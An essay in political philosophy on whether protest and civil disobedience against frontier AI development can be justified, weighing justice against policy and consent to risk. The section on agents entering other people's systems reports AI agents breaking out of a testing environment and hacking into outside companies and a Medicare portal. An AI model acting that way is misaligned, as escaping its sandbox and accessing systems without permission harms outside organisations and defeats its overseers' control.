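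Making a policy more burdensome to pursue can sometimes be justified in a dispute about justice, because a majority has no right to oppress a minority. It is much harder to justify in a dispute about what policy would be best for everyone, because people use majority rule to settle such questions. A minority that makes the chosen policy too burdensome to pursue puts its own judgement of the common good in place of the majority's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dworkin among the writers who compare this to blackmail.

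Policy-based protest can still be acceptable if it persuades, for instance when people cannot get a hearing in any other way. But Dworkin doubted that trespassing on a base made a complicated question of military strategy easier to understand. He suspected the protesters were mostly trying to make the policy more burdensome to pursue. He concluded that civil disobedience over an issue like the missiles is very hard to justify, whatever one thinks of deterrence.

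AI protest can be about policy or justice, depending on the protester's reasons. Someone who opposes AI because it might kill everyone, as a meteor might, is making a claim about policy, while the objection that a few companies are risking other people's lives is a claim about justice.

However, as with driving, a lack of consent does not by itself make the risk unjust. People who opposed the missiles had not consented to them either, and if that were enough to make the missiles unjust, Dworkin's third kind would include almost no cases. AI campaigners need a further complaint, such as unfairness in who decides or who benefits.

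### Replies to Dworkin

Dworkin challenged defenders of the protests to show how a working theory could accept them. Norman (1986) took up the challenge in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*. Like Dworkin, he was dissatisfied with the usual advice that disobedience may be justified if the issue is serious enough and other methods have failed, because it leaves all the practical questions open. He therefore welcomed Dworkin's attempt to sort protests by the convictions behind them, but he rejected Dworkin's conclusion about nuclear weapons.

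One reply accepts Dworkin's terms and argues that the missiles were a matter of justice. NATO's deterrent worked by threatening to kill people in the Soviet bloc, including children, who had no vote in the West and had done nothing to deserve death. On this view, a protester who objected to that threat was objecting to an injustice, not just disagreeing about what would keep Europe safe.

This argument does not carry over easily to AI. Nuclear deterrence requires a threat to kill, whereas an AI company would prefer that its systems never hurt anyone. An AI campaigner therefore has to condemn recklessness, and whether an act is reckless depends largely on how likely it is to cause harm. That returns her to the dispute about probabilities that made AI look like a policy question.

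Another reply is that the protests were a form of persuasion, and that Dworkin misunderstood both the protesters and civil disobedience. On this view, breaking the law at a missile base was a dramatic way to make an argument, and anybody who rules it out must rule out civil disobedience in general. The history of the civil rights movement supports this reply, because persuasion and pressure often went together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that after the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King decided that appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power".

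We can still tell the strategies apart by asking how an act could succeed. A few dozen people blocking a gate could not make the missiles too expensive for NATO, so they could succeed only by changing minds. A small sit-in at an AI company costs the company almost nothing, and the protesters' best hope is that the public will ask why they did it. Sabotage that shut down a data centre would delay the company even if nobody agreed with the saboteurs. Dworkin's objection therefore has little force against the sit-in but a good deal against the sabotage.

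According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin argued in 1987 that the distinction between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary, and that civil disobedience should also serve the common good, including in international and climate policy. He is right that the line is hard to draw, because a policy mistake that destroyed a society would also destroy its just institutions.

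But dropping the distinction gives the other side the same freedom. Some patients might believe that AI will soon cure their disease and that safety rules will delay the cure by five years. If a sincere belief about the common good can justify blocking an AI company's gates, the patients' belief can justify blocking the regulator's offices. Rawls makes a related point when he says that if one minority may break the law, so may any other in a relevantly similar position. A campaigner who wants to deny the patients that right needs a reason other than confidence in her own forecast.

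### Decisions that a later majority cannot undo

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended the missile protests by questioning how far majority rule extends. Habermas (1985) argues that civil disobedience can help to uphold democratic principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling it "the guardian of legitimacy" and cites his view that a confident democracy treats it as a normal part of its political culture. The entry also places him with Rawls and Dworkin among those who would keep civil disobedience out of policy disputes. His defence of the missile protesters fits that restriction if they objected that a majority vote could not legitimately settle the matter.

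People who lose a vote have good reason to accept the result if they may win the next one and reverse the decision. They have less reason to accept what Habermas calls "momentous decisions of an irreversible nature". A later majority could remove missiles from a base but could not undo a nuclear war.

The same reasoning applies to some decisions about AI. If a company publishes a model's numerical weights, other people can copy them and no legislature can get every copy back. If AI systems took lasting control from humans, no later vote could return it. But a permit to build a data centre is fairly easy to withdraw. Habermas's argument supports protest against particular steps more readily than protest against AI research in general. A campaigner might reply that reversible steps can lead to an irreversible one, and that nobody may recognise the last safe moment until it has passed.

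William Smith (2008), in *Civil Disobedience and Social Power*, gives two reasons to doubt that irreversibility makes such a difference. First, societies have to make momentous decisions somehow, and a majority vote may be the only feasible and fair method if basic rights are secure and the debate is reasonably open. Second, people disagree about which decisions are momentous or irreversible, a point Smith credits to Lasse Thomassen. The patients who hope for a cure could say that delay is irreversible too, since some of them will die waiting. They would be right, but unlike human extinction, their deaths would leave later generations able to change course.

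William Smith prefers to defend civil disobedience as a response to inequalities of social power that distort democratic decisions. For AI, this would shift attention from the size of the danger to how a legislature reached its decision. If developers had used their wealth and expertise to dominate the hearings, a protest could help to correct the imbalance. The citizen would need evidence of that influence, beyond the fact of having lost the vote.

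### How far the missile precedent fits AI

The missiles and AI both look like matters of policy for the same reasons. In each case, experts disagree about the danger, and supporters promise a benefit that might outweigh it. NATO governments promised security, and AI companies promise medicines and prosperity. Supporters also say that holding back alone would be dangerous because a rival would gain the advantage.

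Nuclear weapons and AI both expose foreigners to danger, which weakens the case for deferring to a majority. A nuclear war could have killed people in neutral Switzerland, who had no say in the West German parliament's decisions. Rawls deliberately limits his conditions for civil disobedience to injustices within one society, so we cannot use them to decide how much a national vote counts when most of the people at risk live elsewhere. If Americans vote to accept a risk from AI, they may have to respect the result as fellow citizens, but a Kenyan has no such reason to accept it.

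Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating political authority*, criticises Rawls for treating a political order as either legitimate or illegitimate as a whole, and proposes to separate the different kinds of authority it may have or lack. Applied to AI, his proposal would allow a government to have full authority over taxes and trespass but none to approve a danger to the whole world. Americans would then have to obey ordinary laws, but would not have to treat their government's approval of AI risk as settling the matter.

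The main difference between the cases is that elected governments chose to station the missiles, whereas private companies choose to train frontier AI systems. Protesters who tried to make the missile deployment harder were therefore working against a democratic decision. Training may be legal only because no legislature has considered it, and in that case a protest that makes it more expensive overrides a company's board rather than a majority of voters. Dworkin's charge of blackmail is much weaker here, because nobody owes a board the deference that citizens owe a vote. The scholars the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point accept private bodies, including banks and laboratories, as legitimate targets of civil disobedience.

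In *Domination and Disobedience*, Guy Aitchison argues that protesters in a democracy can be justified in using coercion to counteract powerful actors who dominate its decisions. An AI company with enough influence over legislators might be such an actor. Aitchison rejects a standard liberal view on which protesters should convince the majority and not coerce it. He also proposes democratic limits on coercive tactics, since a movement that can force others to comply may itself become a source of arbitrary power.

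The first of two answers open to a defender of the policy view is that choosing not to regulate can be a democratic decision. The legislature in the example heard the evidence and rejected the licensing bill, so protesters who try to impose a similar restriction by force are overriding a vote, even if their target is a company. The protesters' position is stronger in a country whose legislature has never considered the question.

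Second, lawful methods have more scope when a private company controls the risk. Opponents of the missiles had to persuade governments to give up their own policy, whereas opponents of an AI company can ask the government to restrain someone else. A legislature that has ignored them can still overrule the company later. Rawls allows civil disobedience once past attempts show that the majority is immovable or apathetic, which is harder to show when the majority has barely considered the issue.

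## The argument that asteroids and pandemics ground the same duties

The parity view accepts that citizens have a duty of justice to act against AI risk but denies that AI is special, because an asteroid or a natural virus can create the same duty. If a parliament refuses to pay for telescopes that would find a dangerous asteroid in time, its citizens can blame the parliament even though no one is to blame for the asteroid. The duty of justice might then require them to campaign for the telescopes, just as it might require them to campaign for controls on AI. No philosopher seems to have defended this view as a reply to the argument about AI. It is a reconstruction that combines Rawls with *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) by the political theorist Judith Shklar.

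### Protection from nature as a matter of justice

The duty of mutual aid, like Delmas's Samaritan ground, is equally strong for equal dangers, whatever their cause. A defender of the AI argument can accept this and reply that AI risk is also unjust, which gives citizens a reason to act on it that they don't have in the case of the asteroid.

The parity view therefore has to show that natural hazards involve the duty of justice as well. The argument goes like this:

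1. Just institutions protect people from grave dangers when they can do so at reasonable cost, whether a danger comes from nature or from other people.
2. Institutions that fail to give this protection are therefore unjust.
3. The reform part of the duty of justice requires people to help create just arrangements where they are missing.
4. So people have a duty of justice to help create protection from asteroids and pandemics where it is missing.

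Rawls gives premise 1 some support. In section 17 of *A Theory of Justice*, he says that natural facts are neither just nor unjust, but that the way institutions deal with them can be either. He is thinking of facts such as who is born with which talents, but the original position seems to extend the point to threats such as viruses. People in that position, who do not know whether they will live beside a volcano or a chemical plant, would want a state that protected them from both.

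Other philosophers would reject premise 1. Thomas Nagel argued in "Justice and Nature" (1997) that a society is more strictly responsible for disadvantages its own institutions create than for natural ones. People still have humanitarian reasons to relieve natural misfortune, but on his view those reasons may lack the special priority of justice.

Robert Nozick went further and limited the state to protecting people's rights, chiefly against force, theft and fraud. An asteroid violates nobody's rights, which seems to imply that a state may not tax people to deflect one. The American law professor Sasha Volokh accepted that conclusion in a 2011 blog post. On such a view, AI and asteroids would differ greatly, because a state could restrain an AI company that risked people's lives but could not make anyone pay to deflect an asteroid.

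Few people will accept Volokh's conclusion, but rejecting it does not establish premise 1. Nagel could say that the state should deflect the asteroid because this would save a great many lives, without saying that failing to deflect it would be unjust.

### Misfortune and passive injustice

Nagel's view assumes that we can tell injustice from misfortune, but Shklar doubted that anyone can draw a firm line between them. *Injustice and the Victim's Voice* (Yack 1991), a review of her book, illustrates the point with an earthquake. Nobody causes an earthquake, so it is a misfortune for the people it injures. But they also suffer an injustice if less complacent officials could have prevented much of the harm. Technology and ideology both affect which suffering people regard as unavoidable. Officials have an interest in calling a disaster bad luck, because nobody can then hold them responsible.

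The line between misfortune and injustice also moves over time. De Gruyter's *Injustice in the Era of Covid-19* applies the idea to the pandemic, noting that a misfortune of a hundred years ago can become an injustice once people can prevent it or respond properly. In 1918, scientists had not yet identified the influenza virus, so no government could have supplied a vaccine against it. By 2021 there were vaccines against Covid-19, and a government that could supply them but didn't may have wronged its people.

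Shklar calls the failure to stop a wrong "passive injustice", an idea she takes from Cicero. In *Giving Injustice Its Due*, a lecture she gave at Yale in 1988, she describes a cashier who short-changes an elderly shopper by $2.50 and brushes off his complaint. The woman next to him in the queue says nothing. The store manager refuses to help because she wants to keep her staff happy, and a small-claims court turns him away because it takes no case under $5. Shklar judges the woman in the queue most harshly, since she would have risked nothing by speaking up. The woman's fault is that she failed as a citizen, not that she lacked charity, as a bad Samaritan does. A citizen's role, on this account, includes voting, keeping informed and objecting when others do wrong.

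According to the lecture, an indifferent ruler who does nothing to prevent or soften natural disasters is also passively unjust. The parity view depends on this claim because it makes neglecting a natural hazard unjust as well as unkind.

The claim applies to ordinary citizens only through their government, however. The lecture's passively unjust citizens all ignore wrongs by other people, such as a neighbour who beats his wife or a colleague who grades students at random. In the asteroid case, officials wrong people by neglecting the asteroid, and a citizen is passively unjust if she lets them. If the officials do their job, she has nothing to resist and can support them by paying her taxes. The parity view therefore doesn't show that citizens owe equal political work on asteroids and AI today, only that they would if institutions neglected both equally.

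It is also hard to say how much protection a state owes. Yack reports that Shklar thought no rule could settle this, because we would have to know everything that officials could have done. She wanted people to treat the question as a political judgement and to listen to the victims first. This is good advice after an earthquake, but it helps less with a catastrophe that has not happened and might leave no survivors. Her approach also fits badly with Rawls's condition that an injustice should be clear before people break the law over it, since officials can nearly always dispute a charge of neglect. AI campaigners face the same problem if they base their case on government inaction.

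### ACT UP and the AIDS epidemic

During the AIDS epidemic, people appealed to justice in resisting the neglect of a natural virus. HIV crossed to humans from chimpanzees in the early twentieth century, and nobody designed or released it. American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981. President Reagan gave his first major speech on the disease in May 1987, after it had killed more than 20,000 Americans. Two months earlier, the writer Larry Kramer and others had founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, in New York.

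Its members broke the law openly. They blocked traffic on Wall Street within weeks of their first meeting. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which they accused of approving treatments too slowly. Police arrested more than 170 of them. In September 1989, seven activists got into the New York Stock Exchange and chained themselves to a balcony to protest the price of AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, cut the price by a fifth a few days later, although members of Congress had also been pressing for a cut.

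The protesters blamed people for the deaths. Vito Russo, an ACT UP member who had AIDS, told a rally in 1988 that if he was dying from anything, it was homophobia, racism, indifference and red tape. In Shklar's terms, he was saying officials had turned a misfortune into an injustice.

ACT UP is strong evidence that citizens can have someone to resist even when a hazard is natural. The group confronted a regulator, a drug company and a president, and its complaints about them would have made just as much sense if the virus had come from a laboratory.

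But part of ACT UP's case does not apply to asteroids. The government had been slow to respond to a disease that mainly killed gay men and people who injected drugs, and the activists believed it would have acted faster for other victims. If a government neglected an asteroid that threatened the whole country, nobody could complain of unequal treatment, because it would be neglecting everyone alike.

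A defender of parity can answer that equal treatment is not enough for justice. A government that let all its citizens starve would treat them equally and still be unjust. An AI catastrophe could also kill everyone, just as an asteroid could, so equal treatment does not distinguish the two risks.

### Asteroid defence and the meteor comparison

Asteroid defence has caused far less conflict than AIDS. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger to Earth, to test whether an impact could change its course. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger asteroid by about 32 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost a little over $300 million and met hardly any political opposition. No industry had a reason to oppose the mission, because nobody makes money from an approaching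 asteroid.

The warning system has worked too. On 27 January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, under a procedure more than ten years old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid was between 53 and 67 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* reports that the odds peaked at 3.1 per cent, the highest astronomers had ever estimated for a possible collision, then fell to zero within months as telescopes tracked the object.

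The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4 only slightly supports some AI campaigners' comparison of AI to a meteor that governments would unite to stop. Governments shared observations and issued a warning, which required little of them. The danger passed before anyone had to pay for a deflection mission or decide who would command it.

Governments have been less diligent when asteroid defence required steady spending. In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across within fifteen years. By the deadline, NASA had found fewer than half. This might be passive injustice, or it might be a sensible choice, since the chance of a large impact in any one year is tiny. Either way, citizens who cared about asteroids had an institution to criticise and a specific target to judge it by.

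A serious deflection mission might also provoke the kind of conflict that DART avoided. If a spacecraft pushed an asteroid too weakly, the impact point could move from one country to another, and whoever launched the mission would have imposed a danger on people in the second country. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.

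In the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, people take control of a natural danger in another way. The American president calls off a mission to deflect a comet because a technology executive wants to mine it for minerals. The comet is still natural, but people who could save everyone have now chosen not to, so from then on the film's protesters are opposing a gamble with their lives, much as AI protesters believe they are.

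### The Pandemic Agreement

Pandemics are a harder test of the meteor comparison because protection from them requires countries to give up things they value. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about fifteen million deaths in its first two years. In May 2025, its member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement to improve how they prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. They left unfinished an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from them. Countries must complete this annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

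Negotiators have not yet finalized the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). In May 2026, they agreed that they needed more time, and another two weeks of talks in July ended without consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the main dispute is over developed countries' demand that people be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then have to share outbreak data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines that companies made from it. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet it, two years will have passed between the adoption of the agreement and the first ratification.

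This record makes it harder to believe that governments would readily unite against a meteor. They had just been through a natural catastrophe and still could not agree on how to share the costs and benefits of preventing another. They might be more willing to cooperate against a meteor about to kill everyone than against a future virus, but that may not be true of a meteor with a 10 per cent chance of arriving in thirty years.

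The dispute also supports the parity view because it is partly about justice. A citizen of a rich country may conclude that her government is asking poorer countries to contribute to everyone's safety while refusing them a fair share of the benefits. If so, the reform part of the duty gives her a reason to press for better terms, even though the virus she fears will come from nature. But a slow negotiation does not prove injustice, since her government might sincerely believe that strict contracts would discourage research and leave everyone with fewer vaccines.

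### When researchers create the danger

A pandemic can also be an imposed risk. In gain-of-function research, scientists make viruses or bacteria more harmful or better at spreading, to predict how they might evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. If such a virus escaped from a laboratory and spread among humans, it could kill people on other continents who had never heard of the experiment.

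In July 2026, the US government decided to stop funding what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy covers work on any biological agent if the work could both produce certain outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and significantly harm society. An earlier policy relied mainly on a list of pathogens. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban can still seek funding, but their institution, federal officials and an independent body must review the work.

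CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that stopping several broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training. The policy affects only federally supported research, though a government working group will consider controls on privately funded work.

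The argument over risky virus experiments closely resembles the argument over AI. In both, a few specialists put everyone at risk and say their work will protect or benefit those same people. Experts disagree about how large the danger is, and critics of a ban say that stopping is dangerous too. If a lack of consent and fair exchange makes AI development unjust, it can also make these experiments unjust. At least one other risk is therefore closely comparable to AI, whether or not asteroids are.

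### What differences remain

The parity view is right that a citizen can find an injustice to oppose in each of these cases, but the cases differ in who has done wrong and what she can do about it. An engineered pandemic here means one that starts from a pathogen people have altered, whether they release it by accident or on purpose.

| Danger | Is there a wrongdoer? | Is there someone to address? | Are the citizen's own institutions complicit? | Can anyone withdraw cooperation? |
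|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Nobody causes it, but officials may neglect it | Governments and space agencies | Only through neglect | Hardly, since no one's work brings the asteroid closer |
| Natural pandemic | Nobody creates the virus, but officials may neglect it and people may spread it carelessly | Governments, health agencies and drug companies | Through neglect, or by blocking fair cooperation | Partly, for example by boycotting a company that overcharges for treatment |
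| Engineered pandemic | Reckless researchers and their funders, or an attacker | Laboratories, funders and regulators, but rarely a secret attacker | Yes, if public money pays for the research | Yes, scientists can refuse the work and funders can stop paying |
| AI | Frontier developers, if imposing the risk is unjust | Developers, investors and governments | Yes, if the state funds or buys the systems, and otherwise by permitting them | Yes, employees, customers and investors can leave |

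Unlike an asteroid, AI risk involves a wrongdoer, so citizens can demand that a company stop training a dangerous system. This does not mean that each citizen must do more about AI, because the company has the first duty to remove the danger and should bear the cost. A citizen might reasonably resent giving up her evenings to prevent a harm that an executive could prevent by cancelling a project. But once the company and the government have both failed to act, she is in much the same position as a citizen whose government ignores an asteroid.

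Complicity is a better reason to think that she owes more. Thomas Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries don't just fail to help the world's poor but share in harming them, by upholding global institutions that foreseeably do so. Someone could extend his argument to a citizen whose taxes pay for a reckless virus experiment or a dangerous AI system. She would then risk breaching a negative duty, and Rawls thinks it plausible that negative duties weigh more than duties to do good. She could not breach that duty in the same way by ignoring an asteroid, because her taxes do nothing to bring it closer. The extension is limited, however, because one taxpayer contributes very little and usually can't choose what her taxes fund. It also gives no extra reason to a citizen whose country has no part in the industry.

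The chance to withdraw cooperation matters most for people inside the industry. An engineer who leaves an AI company stops contributing to the risk, as does a virologist who turns down a dangerous experiment. But an astronomer who resigned over asteroid policy would only make the danger worse. A farmer who has never used AI has no cooperation to withdraw, so for him the main difference between AI and an asteroid is whom he should write to about it.

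These differences separate imposed risks from natural hazards. AI and engineered pandemics are both imposed risks, so none of the differences sets AI apart from every other danger.

Preventing a wrong might matter more than preventing an equal natural harm, even for a citizen with no connection to the AI industry. Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, consider four arguments for giving victims of unjust harm priority over victims of bad luck. They reject the arguments that victims of injustice suffer more, that helping them first would deter future wrongs, and that it would be good for the wrongdoers. They accept that it is impersonally better, meaning better even if nobody in particular benefits, because it serves corrective justice, the value of putting wrongs right. That argument is about people whom somebody has already harmed, so it does not apply directly to a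 catastrophe that has not happened. It might apply to the risk itself if imposing a risk can wrong someone without harming her, as when a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeper and the chamber is empty. Restraining a reckless AI company would then end an ongoing wrong, which deflecting an asteroid would not do. This seems a good reason to choose AI when everything else is equal, but a weak one otherwise. If a citizen could save either ten people from the company or eleven from the asteroid, and she saved the ten, it would be hard to justify her choice to the eleven.

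## Whether anyone has consented to or authorised AI risk

Consent is an issue only when somebody creates a danger. People threatened by an asteroid cannot complain that they never consented, because nobody imposed the risk on them. If frontier developers put everyone at risk without permission, people may have that complaint against them, and the argument for resistance relies on it. Those who see AI as a policy dispute think ordinary democratic politics can supply whatever approval the risk requires.

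People can approve a risk in several ways:

- **Actual consent:** a person understands the risk and agrees to it.
- **Tacit consent:** she shows agreement by her conduct, for example by keeping silent when a chairman asks for objections.
- **Hypothetical consent:** she has not agreed, but would do so if somebody asked her under fair conditions.
- **Democratic authorisation:** a legitimate political procedure approves the risk on behalf of those who bear it.

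Authorisation differs from all forms of consent because it can bind a person who has openly refused.

### Asking everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. The driver at least asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

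Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, and both the possible benefits and the possible losses are vastly larger than in the taxi case. He thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint. But larger benefits, taken alone, are a reason for less restraint. The family might accept the jump if a child in the car were dying and the hospital were across the canal.

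Hardly anyone has actually consented to AI risk, and some people have expressly refused. Morgan (2026) quotes Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser of the protest group Stop AI, who objects that companies are building technologies that could destroy people's lives "when we are telling them not to".

However, a rule against imposing any risk without everyone's consent would forbid most of modern life. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that it would let any resident of a town veto other people's driving and any driver veto a neighbour's coal fire. Häggström accepts this objection. He says that technological progress would stop if every person had a veto, but that it would be misleading to talk of people's informed consent if they had none.

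Limiting the veto to risks that might kill everyone would allow cars and aircraft, but it would still block too much. Suppose a rocket would probably deflect an enormous asteroid but had a tiny chance of turning a near miss into a collision. One person could stop the launch, even if it made everybody much safer.

### Consent through use

Perhaps people accept the risks of AI by using it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 27 per cent volunteered that they had never used AI tools.

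Conduct counts as consent only under certain conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons argued that a person consents by silence only if she knows that her consent is in question, has a reasonable opportunity to object, and would not suffer terribly for objecting. A board member who says nothing when the chairman asks for objections meets these conditions. But a student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis fails the first, since nobody has told her that her question might count as agreement to a risk of human extinction.

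A person who fears flying can avoid the risk of dying as a passenger by taking the train, but an AI user who gives up AI faces the same danger from it as before. Even if her use of AI did express consent, she could consent only for herself, not for the quarter of Americans who have never used AI or for a child in another country.

Using AI may still create responsibilities. For example, Delmas's principle of fairness might give some to paying customers. But these responsibilities would be reasons to act against the risk, whereas tacit consent would weaken a user's complaint about it.

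### What people would agree to

Rawls's original position is a test of hypothetical consent. Hansson doubts that it can settle questions of risk, because people who follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty would give different answers. Rawls favoured "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi thought people should weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value.

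Whether someone would accept the risk from AI can depend on the rule she uses to decide. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone soon, and otherwise gives each person three extra years of life through better medicine. A woman who expects to live another forty years loses 0.8 years in expectation from the danger and gains 2.94 from the medicine. She accepts the risk if she cares only about expected years of life, but refuses it if she follows maximin, because the worst outcome with AI is much worse than the worst outcome without it.

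But life without AI might end in catastrophe too. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a risk of extinction of up to 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. If one of those threats could kill everyone just as soon, the worst outcome is the same either way, and maximin no longer requires the woman to refuse.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving thirty-five of them would be 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or slightly less than half. People who would accept 2 per cent in total would therefore have to reject most of those releases.

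Even if we knew what people would accept, that would not amount to their permission. Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a painting whose owner would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. That does not entitle anyone to force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday. Hypothetical agreement can help show that an arrangement is fair, but it cannot replace actual agreement.

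### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, offers a way to permit driving without giving up people's rights. To decide what can override the right against exposure to risk that the entry proposes, he considers a series of rules, each of which corrects a fault in the one before:

1. A risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to anybody. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours whenever its customers gained enough.
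2. The greater benefit must go to the person at risk. This would forbid driving, since a stranger's trip across town does nothing for the pedestrians he passes.
3. People may also share a system in which they all run the same risk and each of them gains overall. This permits driving, but it does not let people exchange one kind of risk for another.
4. People may exchange different risks, as long as the whole system works to each person's advantage. One woman can live beside a factory whose products she never buys, while its customers live beside the factory that supplies her.
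5. The system must also be fair. Otherwise, a sheltered upper class could leave all the dangerous jobs to workers who were barely better off than they would be outside society.

Hansson provisionally accepts the last rule, which lets people expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves her better off. This answers the objection about driving and flying because it gives nobody a veto. But anyone who imposes a risk must still be able to justify it to each person who bears it, however large the total benefit.

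Applying Hansson's rule to AI, which he was not writing about, means asking whether the risk is reciprocal, whether victims can get compensation, whether public rules limit the danger, and who benefits.

| Question | Driving | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk reciprocal? | Largely, since most adults may drive | Hardly, since few people can build such systems, though developers share the danger |
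| Can victims get compensation? | Usually, because many countries make drivers buy insurance | Possibly for smaller harms, but not after human extinction |
| Do public rules limit the risk? | Yes, through licences, speed limits and vehicle tests | In part, and much more in some places than in others |
| Who benefits? | Most people, including non-drivers who need deliveries or ambulances | Owners and users now, and perhaps everyone later through new medicines |

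AI risk is not very reciprocal, but this is not decisive, because Hansson allows people to exchange different kinds of risk. A farmer might accept some danger from AI in return for better medicine, while AI engineers accept some danger from his pesticides.

Compensation is a more serious problem. Insurance helps make unequal risks fair because those who gain from a risk compensate those it harms. The United States requires operators of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and, after a large accident, to contribute to a common fund, though it caps what they owe. A similar scheme could cover a cyberattack by an AI system, but no scheme could cover extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

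People's share of the benefits also depends on what we compare AI with. A developer could compare it with a world without AI and say that everyone will be better off. But someone who bears the risk may ask why they could not have the same medicines more safely a few years later. That question seems fair given Hansson's example of the two classes, since he does not think a small advantage over having no system at all is enough.

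Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent expect more good than harm. Those who expect more harm may be mistaken, but Hansson's rule requires somebody to give them reasons.

His rule therefore improves the second premise of the argument for resistance. The complaint should be that AI developers impose a grave risk outside any fair system of exchange, not simply that they failed to ask everyone. This complaint is harder to dismiss but requires more evidence.

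### Agents that entered other people's systems

Sometimes it is obvious who should have given permission. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company where developers share AI models. In other cases that year, developers' agents entered an Australian Medicare portal, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

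These organisations could have consented, unlike the world's whole population. Hugging Face could have agreed to serve as a target, as companies do when they pay security experts to attack their networks. Impracticality is therefore no defence for not asking them.

The incidents also weaken the idea that a developer's tests concern only the developer. If a model can harm outsiders during testing, a company can't claim that the public needs no say just because the model hasn't been released.

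But these cases are poor evidence that society has not authorised AI development in general. A driver who crashes through a garden fence wrongs its owner, but the crash does not show that the public never approved of driving. It does give the public a reason to ask whether the rules are strict enough and whether the driver will pay for the fence. We also cannot infer from the break-ins how likely a catastrophe is, though they show that developers have failed to keep some of their systems within the limits they set.

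Pointer adds that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. This may have been the right decision, but if a company can decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, the public depends on its judgement even when it chooses caution.

### Russian roulette and the duty of governments

The computer scientist Stuart Russell said at a summit in New Delhi that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

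The comparison to Russian roulette captures the lack of permission but misleads in other ways. One bullet in six chambers gives known odds, and the person at gunpoint gains nothing from the game, whereas experts disagree about the odds with AI, and the people at risk may benefit from it. Someone who thought the danger tiny and the benefits huge would reject the comparison but could still think consent matters.

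Russell also believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop but cannot do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. This makes their position different from that of a man playing Russian roulette, who can put the revolver down. If Russell is right, only governments can stop the companies, which makes governments' failure to act more serious.

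Although Häggström rejects a personal veto, he argues that companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, so he thinks going ahead without clear democratic approval looks like an injustice. To obtain that approval, he says, countries would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

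This standard is too demanding. Few countries have held an election mainly about aviation or vaccines, yet legislatures have authorised both. A more reasonable test is whether a legislature has knowingly considered a risk, heard from people on different sides, and allowed the activity on terms it can later change.

### What the law allows

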